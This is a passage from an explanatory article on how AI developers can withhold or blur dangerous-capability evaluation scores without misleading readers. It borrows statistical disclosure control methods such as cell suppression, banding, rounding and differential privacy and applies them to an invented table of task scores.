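# How AI labs can disclose that dangerous-capability results were withheld or altered without revealing them

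## What do labs leave out of published dangerous-capability evaluations?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests on their own systems, and government institutes and outside evaluators run them too. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, or uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who do not.

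Dangerous-capability results affect what companies release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. What a result means also depends on which version of the model the evaluators tested. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) distinguish pre-mitigation tests, run on a version that refuses nothing, from post-mitigation tests, run on the version with refusal training and filters. The first kind estimates what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, and the second estimates what an attacker can get despite them.

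Readers outside the company mostly find these results in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also commits the company to publishing a broader risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Each report must include the threats considered, the evidence on capabilities, the safeguards, and an argument about whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) made part of this law. It requires developers of the largest models, if their revenue exceeds $500 million, to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. Because the law requires only summaries, even a fully compliant report leaves out a great deal.

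Labs leave some information out deliberately because biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that what helps a vaccine researcher can also help someone who wants to start an outbreak. A report about a model's biological knowledge can be dual-use too. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard may come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb. It may also come from drawing attention to particular facts. Someone looking for a way to do harm has a huge number of possibilities to search through, and a study that concentrates on the worst vulnerabilities, as a good dangerous-capability evaluation does, shortens that search even if every fact in the study was already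 public.

### The layers of a result

Suppose a lab gives a model 200 biology questions, 50 in each of four areas, and the model answers 122 correctly. "The result" could mean any of six things, and the lab can publish some and withhold others. No standard prescribes these six categories, but they separate the information that is dangerous to publish from the information readers need.

| Layer | In the invented case | Hazard if published | What it lets the public judge |
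|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold determination | "The model does not reach our biological-weapons threshold" | Low, though a "yes" draws attention | Whether the lab's own policy calls for stronger safeguards |
| Aggregate score | 61 per cent | Usually low | How the model compares with people and earlier models |
| Score by area | 48, 52, 56 and 88 per cent | Attention: it shows where the model helps most | Whether the average hides a peak |
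| Task text | The questions and answer key | Data: the answers may be instructions | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| Transcript | The model's full answers | Data, in the model's own words | Whether the grading was fair |
| Elicitation method | The prompts, tools and extra training used to draw out the ability | A recipe for repeating it | Whether the lab tried hard enough |

The threshold determination is the developer's published judgement of whether a model has reached a risk level named in its safety policy. Readers need it more than any other layer, but they can do little with it without the supporting evidence. Anthropic's policy counts a report as "significantly redacted" when the gaps leave readers of the public version unable to assess meaningfully whether they agree with the company's conclusions. This standard rests on materiality, which is whether the withheld information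 would change a reader's view of the report's conclusions. By that test, one missing number may matter more than a hundred redacted lines of laboratory protocol.

A lab can publish the aggregate score with little risk, but readers need more information to interpret it. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international network of government evaluation bodies, recommends a confidence interval with almost every score. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95 per cent interval is 74 to 89. In the invented case, the fourth area's score of 88 per cent has an interval of roughly 76 to 94, against 42 to 69 for the next-best area, so the peak is not a chance result of a short test. A safety researcher would want to know about this peak more than anything else about the model, and a malicious reader would want to know about it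 too.

The conflict is milder for task text, because outsiders can judge a test fairly well without reading its tasks. The AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators describe how they built and validated a hazardous dataset and provide metadata, possibly with synthetic examples, instead of publishing the contents. Elicitation methods are harder to disclose safely. Readers can learn much less from a low score if the lab spent an afternoon on prompting than if it spent a month giving the model tools and extra training. But a full account of that month would also show readers how to get the model to do dangerous work.

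### Four reasons for holding back

Labs and evaluators usually justify omissions by citing the risk of misuse, security, trade secrets, or the need to keep test questions out of training data. California permits redactions that protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and redactions that other laws require. Anthropic's list overlaps only partly with California's. Anthropic names legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety, and personal privacy, and adds that its list is not complete. Neither list includes keeping test questions out of training data, a reason that appears in the evaluators' own guidance. Labs and evaluators can be much more open about what is missing for some of these four reasons than for others.

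The easiest reason for a lab to disclose is that it wants to keep test questions out of training data. Once a test is on the internet, later models may train on it, and their scores then stop predicting how they will do on anything new. A lab can state this reason, along with the number of questions it is withholding, because the reason holds whatever the model scored. The AAIMES Network treats the right share to withhold as an open question, but thinks it has to be large because developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training. PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that NIST, the US standards institute, has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen. This reason covers questions, answers and any transcript that repeats them, but it does not cover scores, so a lab that cites it for a missing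 score needs to explain further.

A lab can also say that it withheld trade secrets without revealing how dangerous the model is. Publishing them would create what Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard, in which a rival firm obtains something valuable. The lab could write, for example, "We omit details of our training data for commercial reasons." But the lab benefits from such omissions, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting a real trade secret or hiding something embarrassing.

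Security concerns are usually temporary. A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, stops being useful to attackers once the developer fixes it, so a lab can promise to publish later. Until it is fixed, even the jailbreak's existence may be sensitive.

Misuse risk is an awkward reason to give for withholding a result. Nobody can patch knowledge of how to make a weapon, so the lab can't promise a date for publishing the result. Citing public safety also hints at what was found, because a lab has little cause to withhold a useless answer on those grounds. Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an enemy who notices the cover-up has a reason to think the hidden idea is worth pursuing. California makes some allowance for this by requiring a developer to describe the character and justification of a redaction only as far as the concerns behind it permit.

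A lab can have several of these reasons for withholding the same passage. A prompt that gets a model to give hazardous biological information is a misuse risk, a security problem and perhaps a trade secret, and the lab chooses which reason to cite. Citing trade secrecy reveals the least to an attacker, but it also keeps the public from knowing that the passage concerned a dangerous capability.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

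The closest thing to an agreed industry practice covers biology only. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025. The brief sorts 18 kinds of information by who should see them:

- The public gets the research question, the scientific domain, high-level methods, a profile of any human participants, the study's limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks. It also gets the names of the models tested*, task examples*, the analysis methodology* and the key high-level findings*.
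- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers, get in-depth evaluation methods, fully specified threat models*, detailed analysis of the results* and a high-level account of how the evaluators enhanced the model*.
- Only the parties responsible for safeguarding against the model's risks, chiefly the developer and in some cases government agencies, see training data, private datasets and specific model vulnerabilities*.

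Eight of the 18 items carry an asterisk, which means that their tier may change with the result. The footnotes loosen two more items by allowing evaluators to keep the biological sub-domain private or describe the participants only in general terms, depending on what they found.

Information can move to a narrower or a wider audience. An analysis method leaves the public tier if its details would specify a capability useful for misuse. A threat model that describes a very large catastrophe should stay mostly private, even among trusted contacts. A vulnerability can be shared more widely after a patch or a preset period, such as 12 months. Before then, the Frontier Model Forum would let trusted networks be told that a model can be exploited, but not which model or how.

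The brief's advice on naming models is not quite consistent. It recommends naming a vulnerable model that is already public, because outside experts can then help fix it. Later, it advises against publishing which model was tested if the results show an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. A lab that finds such a vulnerability in a public model could cite the brief either to name the model or to withhold its name.

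The experts whom the Forum consulted disagreed about whether labs should publish their elicitation methods. Many favored public disclosure, but not enough to put the item in the public tier. The compromise is to describe the methods in more general terms, for example by publishing the number of hours spent enhancing the model or the general fact that it had tools. This seems reasonable, because knowing the hours helps readers judge how seriously to take a low score and is of almost no use to an attacker.

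Some experts hold that a lab making an inability claim, the evaluators' term for a claim that a model lacks a certain capability, should meet a higher standard of transparency on every item. This is because the lab is asking the public to rely on the claim, and there is less to hide if the capability really is absent. When a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful material private and publish little beyond an overall risk level. Both practices are sensible, but together they make the amount of detail in a report depend on what the evaluation found.

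The tiers are still preliminary, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to the end of July 2026, shows no successor. The middle tier exists in practice, at least among companies. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes a channel between member firms, through which the Forum aims to share material too sensitive to publish. Other guidance is no more settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices for transparent evaluation as only beginning to emerge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with STREAM, a reporting checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks.

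The Forum's brief gives evaluators grounds for withholding an item from the public, but it contains no instruction to tell the public that they have done so.

### Silence, notices and altered figures

Take the invented test again, and suppose the full sentence in the lab's internal report reads: "The model answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly, and 88 per cent of those in the fourth area." The lab decides that the second number is a protected item, something it means to keep from readers. It could publish any of these:

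- "The model answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly."
- "The model answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly; we withhold the scores by area to prevent misuse."
- "The model answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly, and more than half of those in the fourth area."

All three versions are true. The first is a silent omission, because readers can't tell that anything is missing. The version with the notice is marked withholding, because readers know that the number exists and roughly why they can't have it. The last is an alteration, which publishes the information in a changed form, here a broad band in place of an exact score. An alteration can also be silent, since readers of "more than half" have no reason to suspect that the true figure is 88 per cent unless the lab adds that it has replaced an exact score with a range. Changing the number itself, say to 70 per cent,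 would go further, because the sentence would then be false. California bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

A redaction, the removal of a passage from a document, can be marked or unmarked. Anthropic commits to disclosing the existence of each redaction in the public version of a risk report. It also aims to add a brief justification, which it expects will often be very general.

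Leaving out results without saying so can mislead readers in more than one way. A reader of the opening version will probably assume that the lab did not score the areas separately, or that it did and nothing stood out. Either way, the reader takes 61 per cent as a fair description of the model, even though the model is far better than that in one area. A more suspicious reader may make the opposite mistake and assume that the lab is hiding something catastrophic wherever there is a gap, although it may have run out of time.

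Bowen and colleagues looked at what leading developers had disclosed about their 2024 models. Meta publicly reported its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, stating that it had detected no meaningful uplift to malicious actors. Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards, which affects how reassuring the result is. Google listed no pre-mitigation evaluations for Gemini 1.5, and the documentation of DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety evaluations.

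Bowen and colleagues conclude from this survey that companies rarely evaluate both versions of a model. They may well be right, but their evidence is what companies published, and a company that tested both versions and reported one would look the same as a company that tested only one. Even specialists who study the gaps in these reports have to guess the reasons for them.

### What statisticians can lend, and where the loan runs out

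Statistical offices have worked for decades on publishing useful figures without exposing the confidential ones underneath, using methods known as statistical disclosure control. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer et al., 2025) divides these methods into two families. Non-perturbative methods withhold detail, by leaving table cells blank (suppression) or merging categories into broader ones (generalisation). Perturbative methods add deliberate errors to the figures. Releasing the original data would be the most useful option but also the riskiest, so the office sets the highest risk it will tolerate and looks for the most useful release within that limit. Throughout, it imagines an intruder, a reader who tries to work out protected information from what the office published. The handbook mentions that these techniques are also used for health data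 and in e-commerce. No established standard extends them to AI evaluations, so any use there is an adaptation.

Some of the methods statistical offices use would suit dangerous-capability evaluations. Statisticians know how to protect a table of scores by area with a total at the bottom, and labs could also plan for readers who try to calculate withheld scores from published ones. But statistical offices protect the many people or firms behind a table and freely publish the overall pattern, since showing it is the table's purpose. A lab may need to keep the overall pattern of its results secret.

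Published results can reveal withheld ones through what statisticians call inferential disclosure, in which a reader infers something with high confidence from the statistical properties of published data, as when house prices reveal incomes. Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues (2009), in *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control*, explain that statistical offices generally do not guard against it, because inference is the purpose of the data and a general pattern is often a poor guide to any one person. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, in *What types of disclosures can take place and be managed*, likewise puts inferential disclosure outside what the techniques are meant to prevent. Neither reason for tolerating it applies to a lab withholding a dangerous-capability result. If a model's published scores in chemistry and laboratory planning let a reader infer that it is strong in the withheld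 area, the reader has learned what the lab was protecting, and because the scores all describe that one model, variation among many respondents doesn't make the inference less certain.

A blank is also more noticeable in an evaluation, which may have only four scores, than in a census table, which can have thousands of cells. Elliot and colleagues picture an intruder who wants to embarrass the statistical office, gain publicity or learn something profitable about a respondent. The reader a lab worries about may instead be a trained biologist or a rival developer, who knows from experience which areas are hard and what a plausible score looks like. If the model has been released, that reader may also be able to question it directly, whereas nobody can re-interview the households behind a census table. If the weights are public, the reader can remove the model's safeguards first.

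Readers also have less reason to trust a lab's decisions about what to withhold than a statistical office's. The office has no stake in whether a particular firm's turnover is high or low, but a lab reporting on its own model might be embarrassed by the figures it decides are too sensitive to publish.

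## How can one score be removed from a table without being recoverable?

If a lab removes one score from a table, readers may still be able to work it out from the numbers around it. Statistical offices regularly face this problem because they publish tables with totals, and anyone can recover a single missing cell in a column by subtracting the other cells from the total. For business statistics, they usually suppress the sensitive cell and blank some harmless ones too, so that subtraction no longer reveals it.

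In a hypothetical example, a lab tests a model on 40 tasks in each of three areas, once with the model's safeguards off and once with them on.

| Tasks solved out of 40 | Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Area B | 31 | 6 | 37 |
| Area C | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 52 | 11 | |

The lab wants to publish everything except the 31, the area B score with safeguards off (called "B-off" below, with the other cells named the same way). Readers also know that the lab's safety policy sets an alarm level of 24 tasks in any one area with safeguards off.

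### Deciding which cells are sensitive

Statistical offices use fixed rules to decide which table cells to blank. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the handbook by Hundepool and colleagues, gives the rules for tables whose cells are sums, such as the total turnover of a region's mining companies. The simplest rule requires each published cell to cover at least *n* companies, usually three. If a region has one mining company, the regional figure is that company's turnover. If it has two, each can subtract its own turnover to find the other's. The US Census Bureau's 1930 business census already followed a similar rule, generally giving figures only for industries with three or more establishments, according to a note quoted in McKenna's *A History of the Economic Census and Disclosure Avoidance* (2019).

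A cell can reveal roughly what one firm reported even if many firms contribute to it. If one firm accounts for 99 per cent of a region's mining turnover, the regional total is a very good estimate of that firm's turnover. A dominance rule therefore treats a cell as sensitive if its *n* largest contributors supply more than *k* per cent of the total.

The p-percent rule takes better account of who is doing the estimating. The best-placed intruder is usually the second-largest firm in the cell, which can subtract its own turnover from the total and use the remainder as an estimate of its biggest rival's. With *X* for the cell total and *x₁* and *x₂* for the two largest contributions, the cell is sensitive if

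*X* − *x₁* − *x₂* < (*p*/100) × *x₁*

The left side is the total contributed by all the other firms, which is also the error in the runner-up's estimate. The rule therefore requires that estimate to be wrong by at least *p* per cent.

In an example from sdcTools, a cell totals 100,000 and the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. Under a dominance rule that withholds a cell only when one firm contributes more than 90 per cent of the total, this cell would be published. But the second-largest firm could then subtract its own 49,000 from the total and estimate its rival's contribution at 51,000, which is only 2 per cent too high. Under a p-percent rule with *p* set at 10, the office withholds the cell because the other firms contribute only 1,000 between them, less than the required 5,000. The handbook recommends the p-percent rule for this reason, and the Census Bureau switched to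 it in 2002.

### Why one blank fails

Statisticians call the cells that an office blanks under these rules primary suppressions. If the lab blanks only B-off, a reader can recover it from the row (37 − 6 = 31) or the column (52 − 12 − 9 = 31). If the lab also blanks B-on, the reader can still recover B-off from the column. To prevent both calculations, the lab has to blank a rectangle, for example all four cells in areas A and B. The three extra blanks are secondary suppressions.

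Readers can no longer calculate B-off exactly, but they can still use the totals to narrow it to a range. Subtracting area C from the column totals shows that the model solved 43 of the A and B tasks with safeguards off and 9 with them on. B-on is therefore between 0 and 9, and since area B totals 37, B-off is between 28 and 37. Statisticians call this range the feasibility interval.

Cox (2009), in *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack*, explains what determines the width of such a range. Because the totals are fixed, adding one task to B-off means removing one from B-on and one from A-off, and adding one to A-on. B-off can rise until one of the shrinking cells reaches zero, and B-on does so first, after 6 steps. B-off can fall until A-on reaches zero, after 3 steps. The range is therefore 31 − 3 to 31 + 6. The protection for a blanked score depends on the size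 of the numbers blanked with it. This is a problem for labs, because the better their safeguards work, the smaller the safeguards-on scores are and the less they protect the safeguards-off scores.

Readers can also narrow the range using knowledge that isn't in the table. Suppose a reader assumes that safeguards never raise a score. Area A totals 15, so A-on can be at most 7, because otherwise it would exceed A-off. B-on must then be at least 2, which narrows the range for B-off to 28–35.

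The alarm level is 24. The reader can't tell whether the model solved 28 tasks or 35, but knows that it passed the alarm level in area B, which may be what the lab was trying to withhold.

The suppression has worked by ordinary statistical standards. A statistical office that wanted readers to be uncertain by 5 per cent either way would need a range of roughly 29.5 to 32.5, and the range here is wider. McKenna mentions a looser test, sliding protection, which many people in the field accept and which requires only that the range be wide enough, wherever it sits around the true value. But when a score has an alarm level, the position of the range matters more than its width.

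### Choosing the extra blanks

With a census table of thousands of cells, offices need a systematic way to pick secondary suppressions, and they treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Each cell *k* has a variable *zₖ*, equal to 1 if the office blanks the cell and 0 if it publishes it, and a cost *cₖ* for losing it. The program looks for the pattern with the lowest total cost,

minimise Σ *cₖzₖ*

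subject to a condition on each sensitive cell. Two made-up tables must exist that both agree with every published figure. In one of them the sensitive cell is at least *r* above its true value, and in the other it is at least *r* below. If both tables exist, readers can't rule out either, and the range they calculate must stretch at least *r* in each direction. The office takes *r* from its sensitivity rule.

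The office sets the costs according to what it thinks its readers need. Setting every cost to 1 gives the fewest blanks, but sdcTools reports that it often blanks large cells, which readers tend to care about most. The Census Bureau began with costs of 1 in the 1970s and later made each cell's cost equal to its value.

In the invented table, the lab could pair area B with area C instead of area A. Either choice adds three blanks. Measured by value, pairing with C hides less, with 17 solved tasks hidden besides the 31, compared with 21 for A. It also protects less, because C-on is only 2 and the range becomes 29–37. So the program pairs B with C if the lab sets *r* at 2, and with A if the lab sets *r* at 3. If *r* is 4 or 5, the program has to blank all six scores.

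To hide whether the model reached 24, the range would have to extend down to 23, which is 8 below the true score. No pattern of blanks inside the table can do that. Even with all six scores removed, readers can use two of the published totals to narrow the range to 26–37. The model solved 37 tasks in area B, counting runs with safeguards on and off, and 11 tasks across all areas with safeguards on. Even if all 11 were in area B, it solved 37 − 11 = 26 there with safeguards off.

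Marking all the blanks the same way doesn't help much either. The Census Bureau prints a "D" in every suppressed cell, primary or secondary, so that readers can't tell which ones it meant to protect. But a reader of the lab's table can calculate that A-off is at most 15, and that only one of the four blanks could reach the alarm level of 24.

People who choose blanks by eye make worse mistakes than this. Cox gives a table with four rows and four columns of figures in which one blank can be recovered, even though every row and column has at least two. The blanks in two of the rows add up to 19, and the blanks in two of the columns add up to 18. The two sets are the same except for one extra cell in the rows, so that cell must be 1. Software does better but is not perfect. sdcTools describes a test on German turnover tax tables in which about 4 to 6 per cent of the sensitive cells were still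 at risk when auditors used all the table's equations together. Since 1992, the Census Bureau has had a program that calculates the range of possible values for each blank and lists the blanks whose range is too narrow. A lab with six scores doesn't need special software, but it does need to check its blanks, which it can do by listing every combination that fits the totals in a spreadsheet.

### What readers can add from elsewhere

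Another weakness of the four-blank pattern is that anyone who learns one blank can calculate the other three. Cox considers a reader with historical data, or a company that knows its own contribution. A lab also has to worry about its customers, because A-on is the model's score with safeguards on, and customers use roughly that version. If the area A tasks come from a public benchmark, a customer can run them, find that the model solves 3, and calculate that B-on is 9 − 3 = 6 and B-off is 37 − 6 = 31. Even an imprecise rerun that gives a score from 2 to 4 narrows B-off to between 30 and 32.

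sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, the handbook's chapter on tables of counts, warns that a cell protected in one table must be protected in every table, because readers could otherwise use one table to recover what another suppresses. A lab's numbers may be spread across a system card, a blog post, a chart and an earlier report on the same model, so the lab would need to check all of them.

Percentages are no safer than counts. Statistical offices can usually ignore tables of ratios, because ratios don't add up the way sums do, but sdcTools makes an exception where readers can estimate the denominators closely. The exception nearly always applies to evaluations, since readers know how many tasks there were. If a report gives a score of 43.3 per cent on 120 tasks, readers can calculate that the model solved 52.

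A lab can reveal a withheld score by printing the range it considers safe, even if it means to help honest readers. If it decides that 8 tasks either way is enough and prints "23 to 39", the score is the midpoint, 31. Cox proves that this can also happen less obviously. Suppose an office assumes that readers can already guess each figure to within some margin, the same above as below, and publishes the exact ranges that follow from those guesses and the totals. Each range is then centred on the true value.

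### Blanking totals, merging areas or dropping the breakdown

No set of blanks inside the table hides whether the model passed the alarm level, so the lab has to leave out something else. The "Total" column on the right is the easiest to drop. It adds together two runs of the same 40 tasks, so the 37 for area B doesn't measure anything, and it contributes the most to exposing the withheld score. Without that column, readers can work out B-off only from the rest of the safeguards-off column. The lab can prevent this by blanking either that column's total or A-off.

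The table below compares these with two more drastic remedies. The ranges assume, as before, that safeguards never raise a score. All four ranges extend well below and well above 24.

| Remedy | Range left for B-off | What an honest reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the row totals; blank B-off and the safeguards-off total | 6–40 | The overall score without safeguards |
| Drop the row totals; blank B-off and A-off | 6–40 | The area A score without safeguards |
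| Merge areas A and B (43 and 9 out of 80) | 3–40 | Any separate view of A and B |
| Publish only 52 and 11 out of 120 | 0–40 | All information about where the model is strong |

Blanking the safeguards-off total is the sturdier of the first two options, because no published sum then contains B-off. The lab must also keep that total, usually its headline number, out of the rest of its report. Statistical offices avoid blanking totals if they can, since the main purpose of their secondary protection, according to sdcTools, is to preserve totals. Blanking A-off instead lets the lab publish the headline number, but B-off stays hidden only as long as nobody discovers A-off. That is a reasonable assumption while only the lab can run the model without safeguards, but a poor one if it has released the weights.

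Both remedies have a worse problem, which the ranges don't show. They leave all the safeguards-on scores in place, so readers can compare the columns. In area A the safeguards cut the score from 12 to 3, a factor of 4, and in area C from 9 to 2, a factor of 4.5. If they work about as well in area B, where the published score is 6, the missing score is between 24 and 27. A reader can't prove this, since 6 and 40 are both still possible, but it is a decent estimate, and it puts the model at or above the alarm level. If the lab instead blanks A-off and leaves the column total, the estimate gets better, because a reader can split the 43 solved tasks between A and B in the same proportion as their safeguards-on scores, which gives about 29 for B.

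Merging prevents this, because B-on becomes part of the 9. Offices also like merging because it doesn't alter the original counts, the totals still add up, and it is easy to explain. For a lab, though, the merged score can mislead. The alarm level is 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent, and the merged score is 43 out of 80, or 54 per cent. An honest reader who compares the two will conclude that the model is below the alarm level, although it is far above it in area B. If the lab merges areas, it should at least say that the alarm level applies to each area separately and that the merged score doesn't show whether the model reached it.

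Dropping the breakdown altogether makes the same fault worse, since the overall score of 52 out of 120 is only 43 per cent. This option protects B-off best but gives safety researchers the least information. It may still be the right choice for a lab that would otherwise publish a table with many scores missing.

All of this is necessary only if the lab wants to hide that the model passed the alarm level. If the lab announces that openly, as a threshold determination, and wants to protect only the exact score, then blanking the four A and B cells protects it reasonably well. Readers can work out that the score is between 28 and 35, but they already knew it was at least 24. Someone could still rerun area A, but the public sees the overall scores, the area C scores and, most importantly, that the model passed the alarm level.

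### A sensitivity rule for capability scores

The methods for calculating ranges and choosing blanks carry over to evaluations, but the rules for deciding which cells are sensitive don't. Bujnowska (2024), in *Statistical Disclosure Control*, lists people, households and businesses among the units to protect, so a cell counts as sensitive when too few units contribute to it or one unit dominates it. A capability score is based on tasks rather than respondents, so these rules don't identify which scores are dangerous.

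Applying the rules anyway would hide the wrong score. Under a minimum count of three, the lab would withhold the 2 in area C, the most reassuring score in the table, and publish the 31, the score that worries it most. The dominance and p-percent rules give the same result if each solved task counts as a contribution of 1. No single task dominates a total of 31, so that score would count as safe to publish.

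The handbook has a better precedent in a passage about software settings. An office sometimes has to suppress a cell for an outside reason, and sdcTools gives the example of exports of military equipment to certain countries. The office suppresses that cell because of its subject, regardless of how many exporters it covers. Foreign trade statistics have another special rule that protects a firm only if it asks, but that rule still depends on the firm's share of the cell.

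An adapted rule for capability scores could likewise select the scores to withhold by subject. Before testing, the lab would list the scores it won't publish by area and test condition, such as "area B with safeguards off". After testing, it would calculate the range that a well-informed reader could work out for each of those scores, using every published figure and stated assumptions about what readers know. A score is protected if its range extends well above and well below every alarm level that applies to it. Unlike the p-percent rule, this test doesn't use a percentage of the true value. The lab should also estimate each score by comparing columns, as a reader would, and check that the estimate doesn't clearly show which side of an alarm level the score is on.

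The lab should also choose the table's layout before testing. If it merges areas only when a score is high, readers who notice the merger can infer that a score was high. The lab can try layouts on made-up results, some high and some low, and keep one that hides the score in every case.

Statistical offices can keep the parameters of their dominance and p-percent rules confidential, which sdcTools calls "absolutely essential", but a lab mostly has to do without this defence. Cox shows that a reader who knows *p* also knows how wide the office had to make each range, and can use that to narrow the range further. The closest equivalent in an evaluation is the alarm level, and if a lab kept it secret, outsiders couldn't check whether the lab was following its own policy. The rule therefore has to protect a withheld score even from readers who know the alarm level exactly.

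Sometimes no table layout can protect the withheld score. If the model had solved 26 tasks in area B with its safeguards on, readers could infer from that number alone that it solved more than 24 with them off. The lab would also have to withhold the safeguards-on score, which describes the model people actually use.

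## How can a figure be blurred or changed without misleading readers?

A lab can publish a score in a less exact form instead of leaving it out, either by generalisation (giving a range, for example) or by perturbation (adding random noise). Both methods can mislead readers badly if the lab doesn't explain what it did to the figure.

In the area B example from the three-area table, the model solved 31 of 40 tasks with its safeguards off, and the lab's alarm level is 24. The lab could publish this score in any of the following forms.

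| Treatment | What the lab prints | Scores that fit | Can readers tell that the model reached 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band, in steps of ten | "30 to 40" | 30–40 | Yes |
| Band straddling the alarm level | "16 to 31" | 16–31 | No |
| Top-coding | "24 or more" | 24–40 | Yes |
| Rounding to the nearest ten | "about 30" | 25–34 | Yes |
| Random noise | "32.4, including noise that is usually under 6" | Probably 27–38 | Almost certainly |

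All of these methods fail if readers can work out the score by subtraction from exact figures elsewhere, so the lab has to protect the surrounding totals too.

### Bands and top-coding

A lab that publishes a band should publish the edges of all the bands it uses. Readers can then compare models and see that the lab didn't draw a special band around one awkward result.

A reported range that starts at the alarm level reveals whether the model reached that level. If the alarm level is 24, for example, publishing "24 or more" discloses that the model reached it. Such a range works only for a lab that means to announce this anyway.

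Moving the edges of the bands helps only for some scores. With bands of ten, the alarm level falls inside the band from 20 to 29, so reporting that band for a model that solved 26 tasks would not reveal whether it reached the alarm level. The band for a model that solved 31 would reveal it, because every score from 30 to 40 is above that level. In any fixed set of bands, only one can contain both 23 and 24, and every other band lies entirely on one side of the alarm level. A lab that wants to hide whether the model reached that level, whatever its score, therefore needs a single band from 0 to 40, which amounts to withholding the score.

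A wide band across the alarm level does work for scores in the middle. The band from 16 to 31 contains eight scores below the alarm level and eight at or above it, so an intruder learns very little about which side the model is on. Honest readers learn just as little, though this is the fact they most need. A reader who takes the midpoint, 23.5, will conclude that the model probably just missed the alarm level, when the model actually beat it by seven tasks. A lab that prints such a band should at least say that the band includes the alarm level and that the lab is deliberately not saying which side the score is on.

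Most labs would do better to say which side of a cut-off a score falls on and blur the exact figure. Top-coding does this by replacing every value above the cut-off with the cut-off and the words "or more". The US Census Bureau has long treated very high incomes this way in the samples of individual records it releases to researchers. In some surveys it has also published the average of the top-coded incomes, so that researchers could still calculate sensible totals. A lab hiding a single score can't do this, because the average would reveal the score.

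Top-coding at 24 shows readers that the model reached the alarm level but hides how far above it the model went. The lab has to publish the cut-off and say that it would have treated any higher score the same way. Top-coding hides more as models improve. If the next model solves 39 tasks, the lab prints "24 or more" again, and readers can't see that the model has gone from good at these tasks to nearly perfect. Adding a second, higher cut-off would let readers see some of that improvement.

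### Rounding

Rounding hides less than it appears to when a test is short. On a 40-task test, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. Readers who know the number of tasks and that scores are rounded to the nearest 10 per cent, with halves rounded up, can work out that "about 80 per cent" means 30, 31, 32 or 33 tasks were completed.

Readers need to know the rounding rule, especially whether it rounds up or down. Suppose the alarm level is 60 per cent and a model solves 23 of 40 tasks, or 57.5 per cent. If the lab rounds to the nearest ten per cent, the model appears to have reached the alarm level when it didn't. If the lab instead rounds down to a multiple of ten tasks, a model that solved 29 appears to have solved 20, which is well below the alarm level, when it actually exceeded it. Neither figure is false if the lab explains the rule, but readers shouldn't have to judge whether a model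 reached a threshold from a number rounded across it. The lab should first compare the exact score with the alarm level, then publish whether the model reached it, and only then round the score.

Some statistical offices, including Statistics Canada, choose the direction of rounding at random. With a base of 5, a count of 31 becomes 30 four times in five and 35 once in five, so the average over many draws is still 31. A reader who sees 30 can tell only that the true count was between 26 and 34. These errors largely cancel out across the thousands of cells in a census, but they can't when a lab publishes a single score.

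### Random noise

A lab can blur a figure without setting fixed bounds on it by adding noise. The lab draws a random number, adds it to the score, and publishes the sum with a description of how it drew the number. The standard measure of how much protection this gives is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006.

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in a single record. In a census, a record is a person's answers. In an evaluation it would be the outcome of one task, so two neighbouring sets of results agree on 39 tasks and differ on the fortieth. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of possible outputs,

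Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Changing one record can't make any published result more than *e*^ε times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and when ε is zero, the output doesn't depend on the data.

The usual way to blur a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is the most that one record can change the count, divided by ε. One task can change the count by 1, so an ε of 0.5 requires a scale of 2. The chance that this noise exceeds *t* tasks in either direction is *e*^(−*t*/2), so 95 per cent of draws leave the published count within about 6 tasks of the true one.

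This hides the result of any single task well. A reader might know how the model did on 39 tasks and want to know whether it solved the last one, which concerns a particular pathogen. The published count can change the reader's odds that the model solved it by a factor of at most *e*^0.5, or about 1.65. A reader who started at 50 per cent would end up between 38 and 62 per cent.

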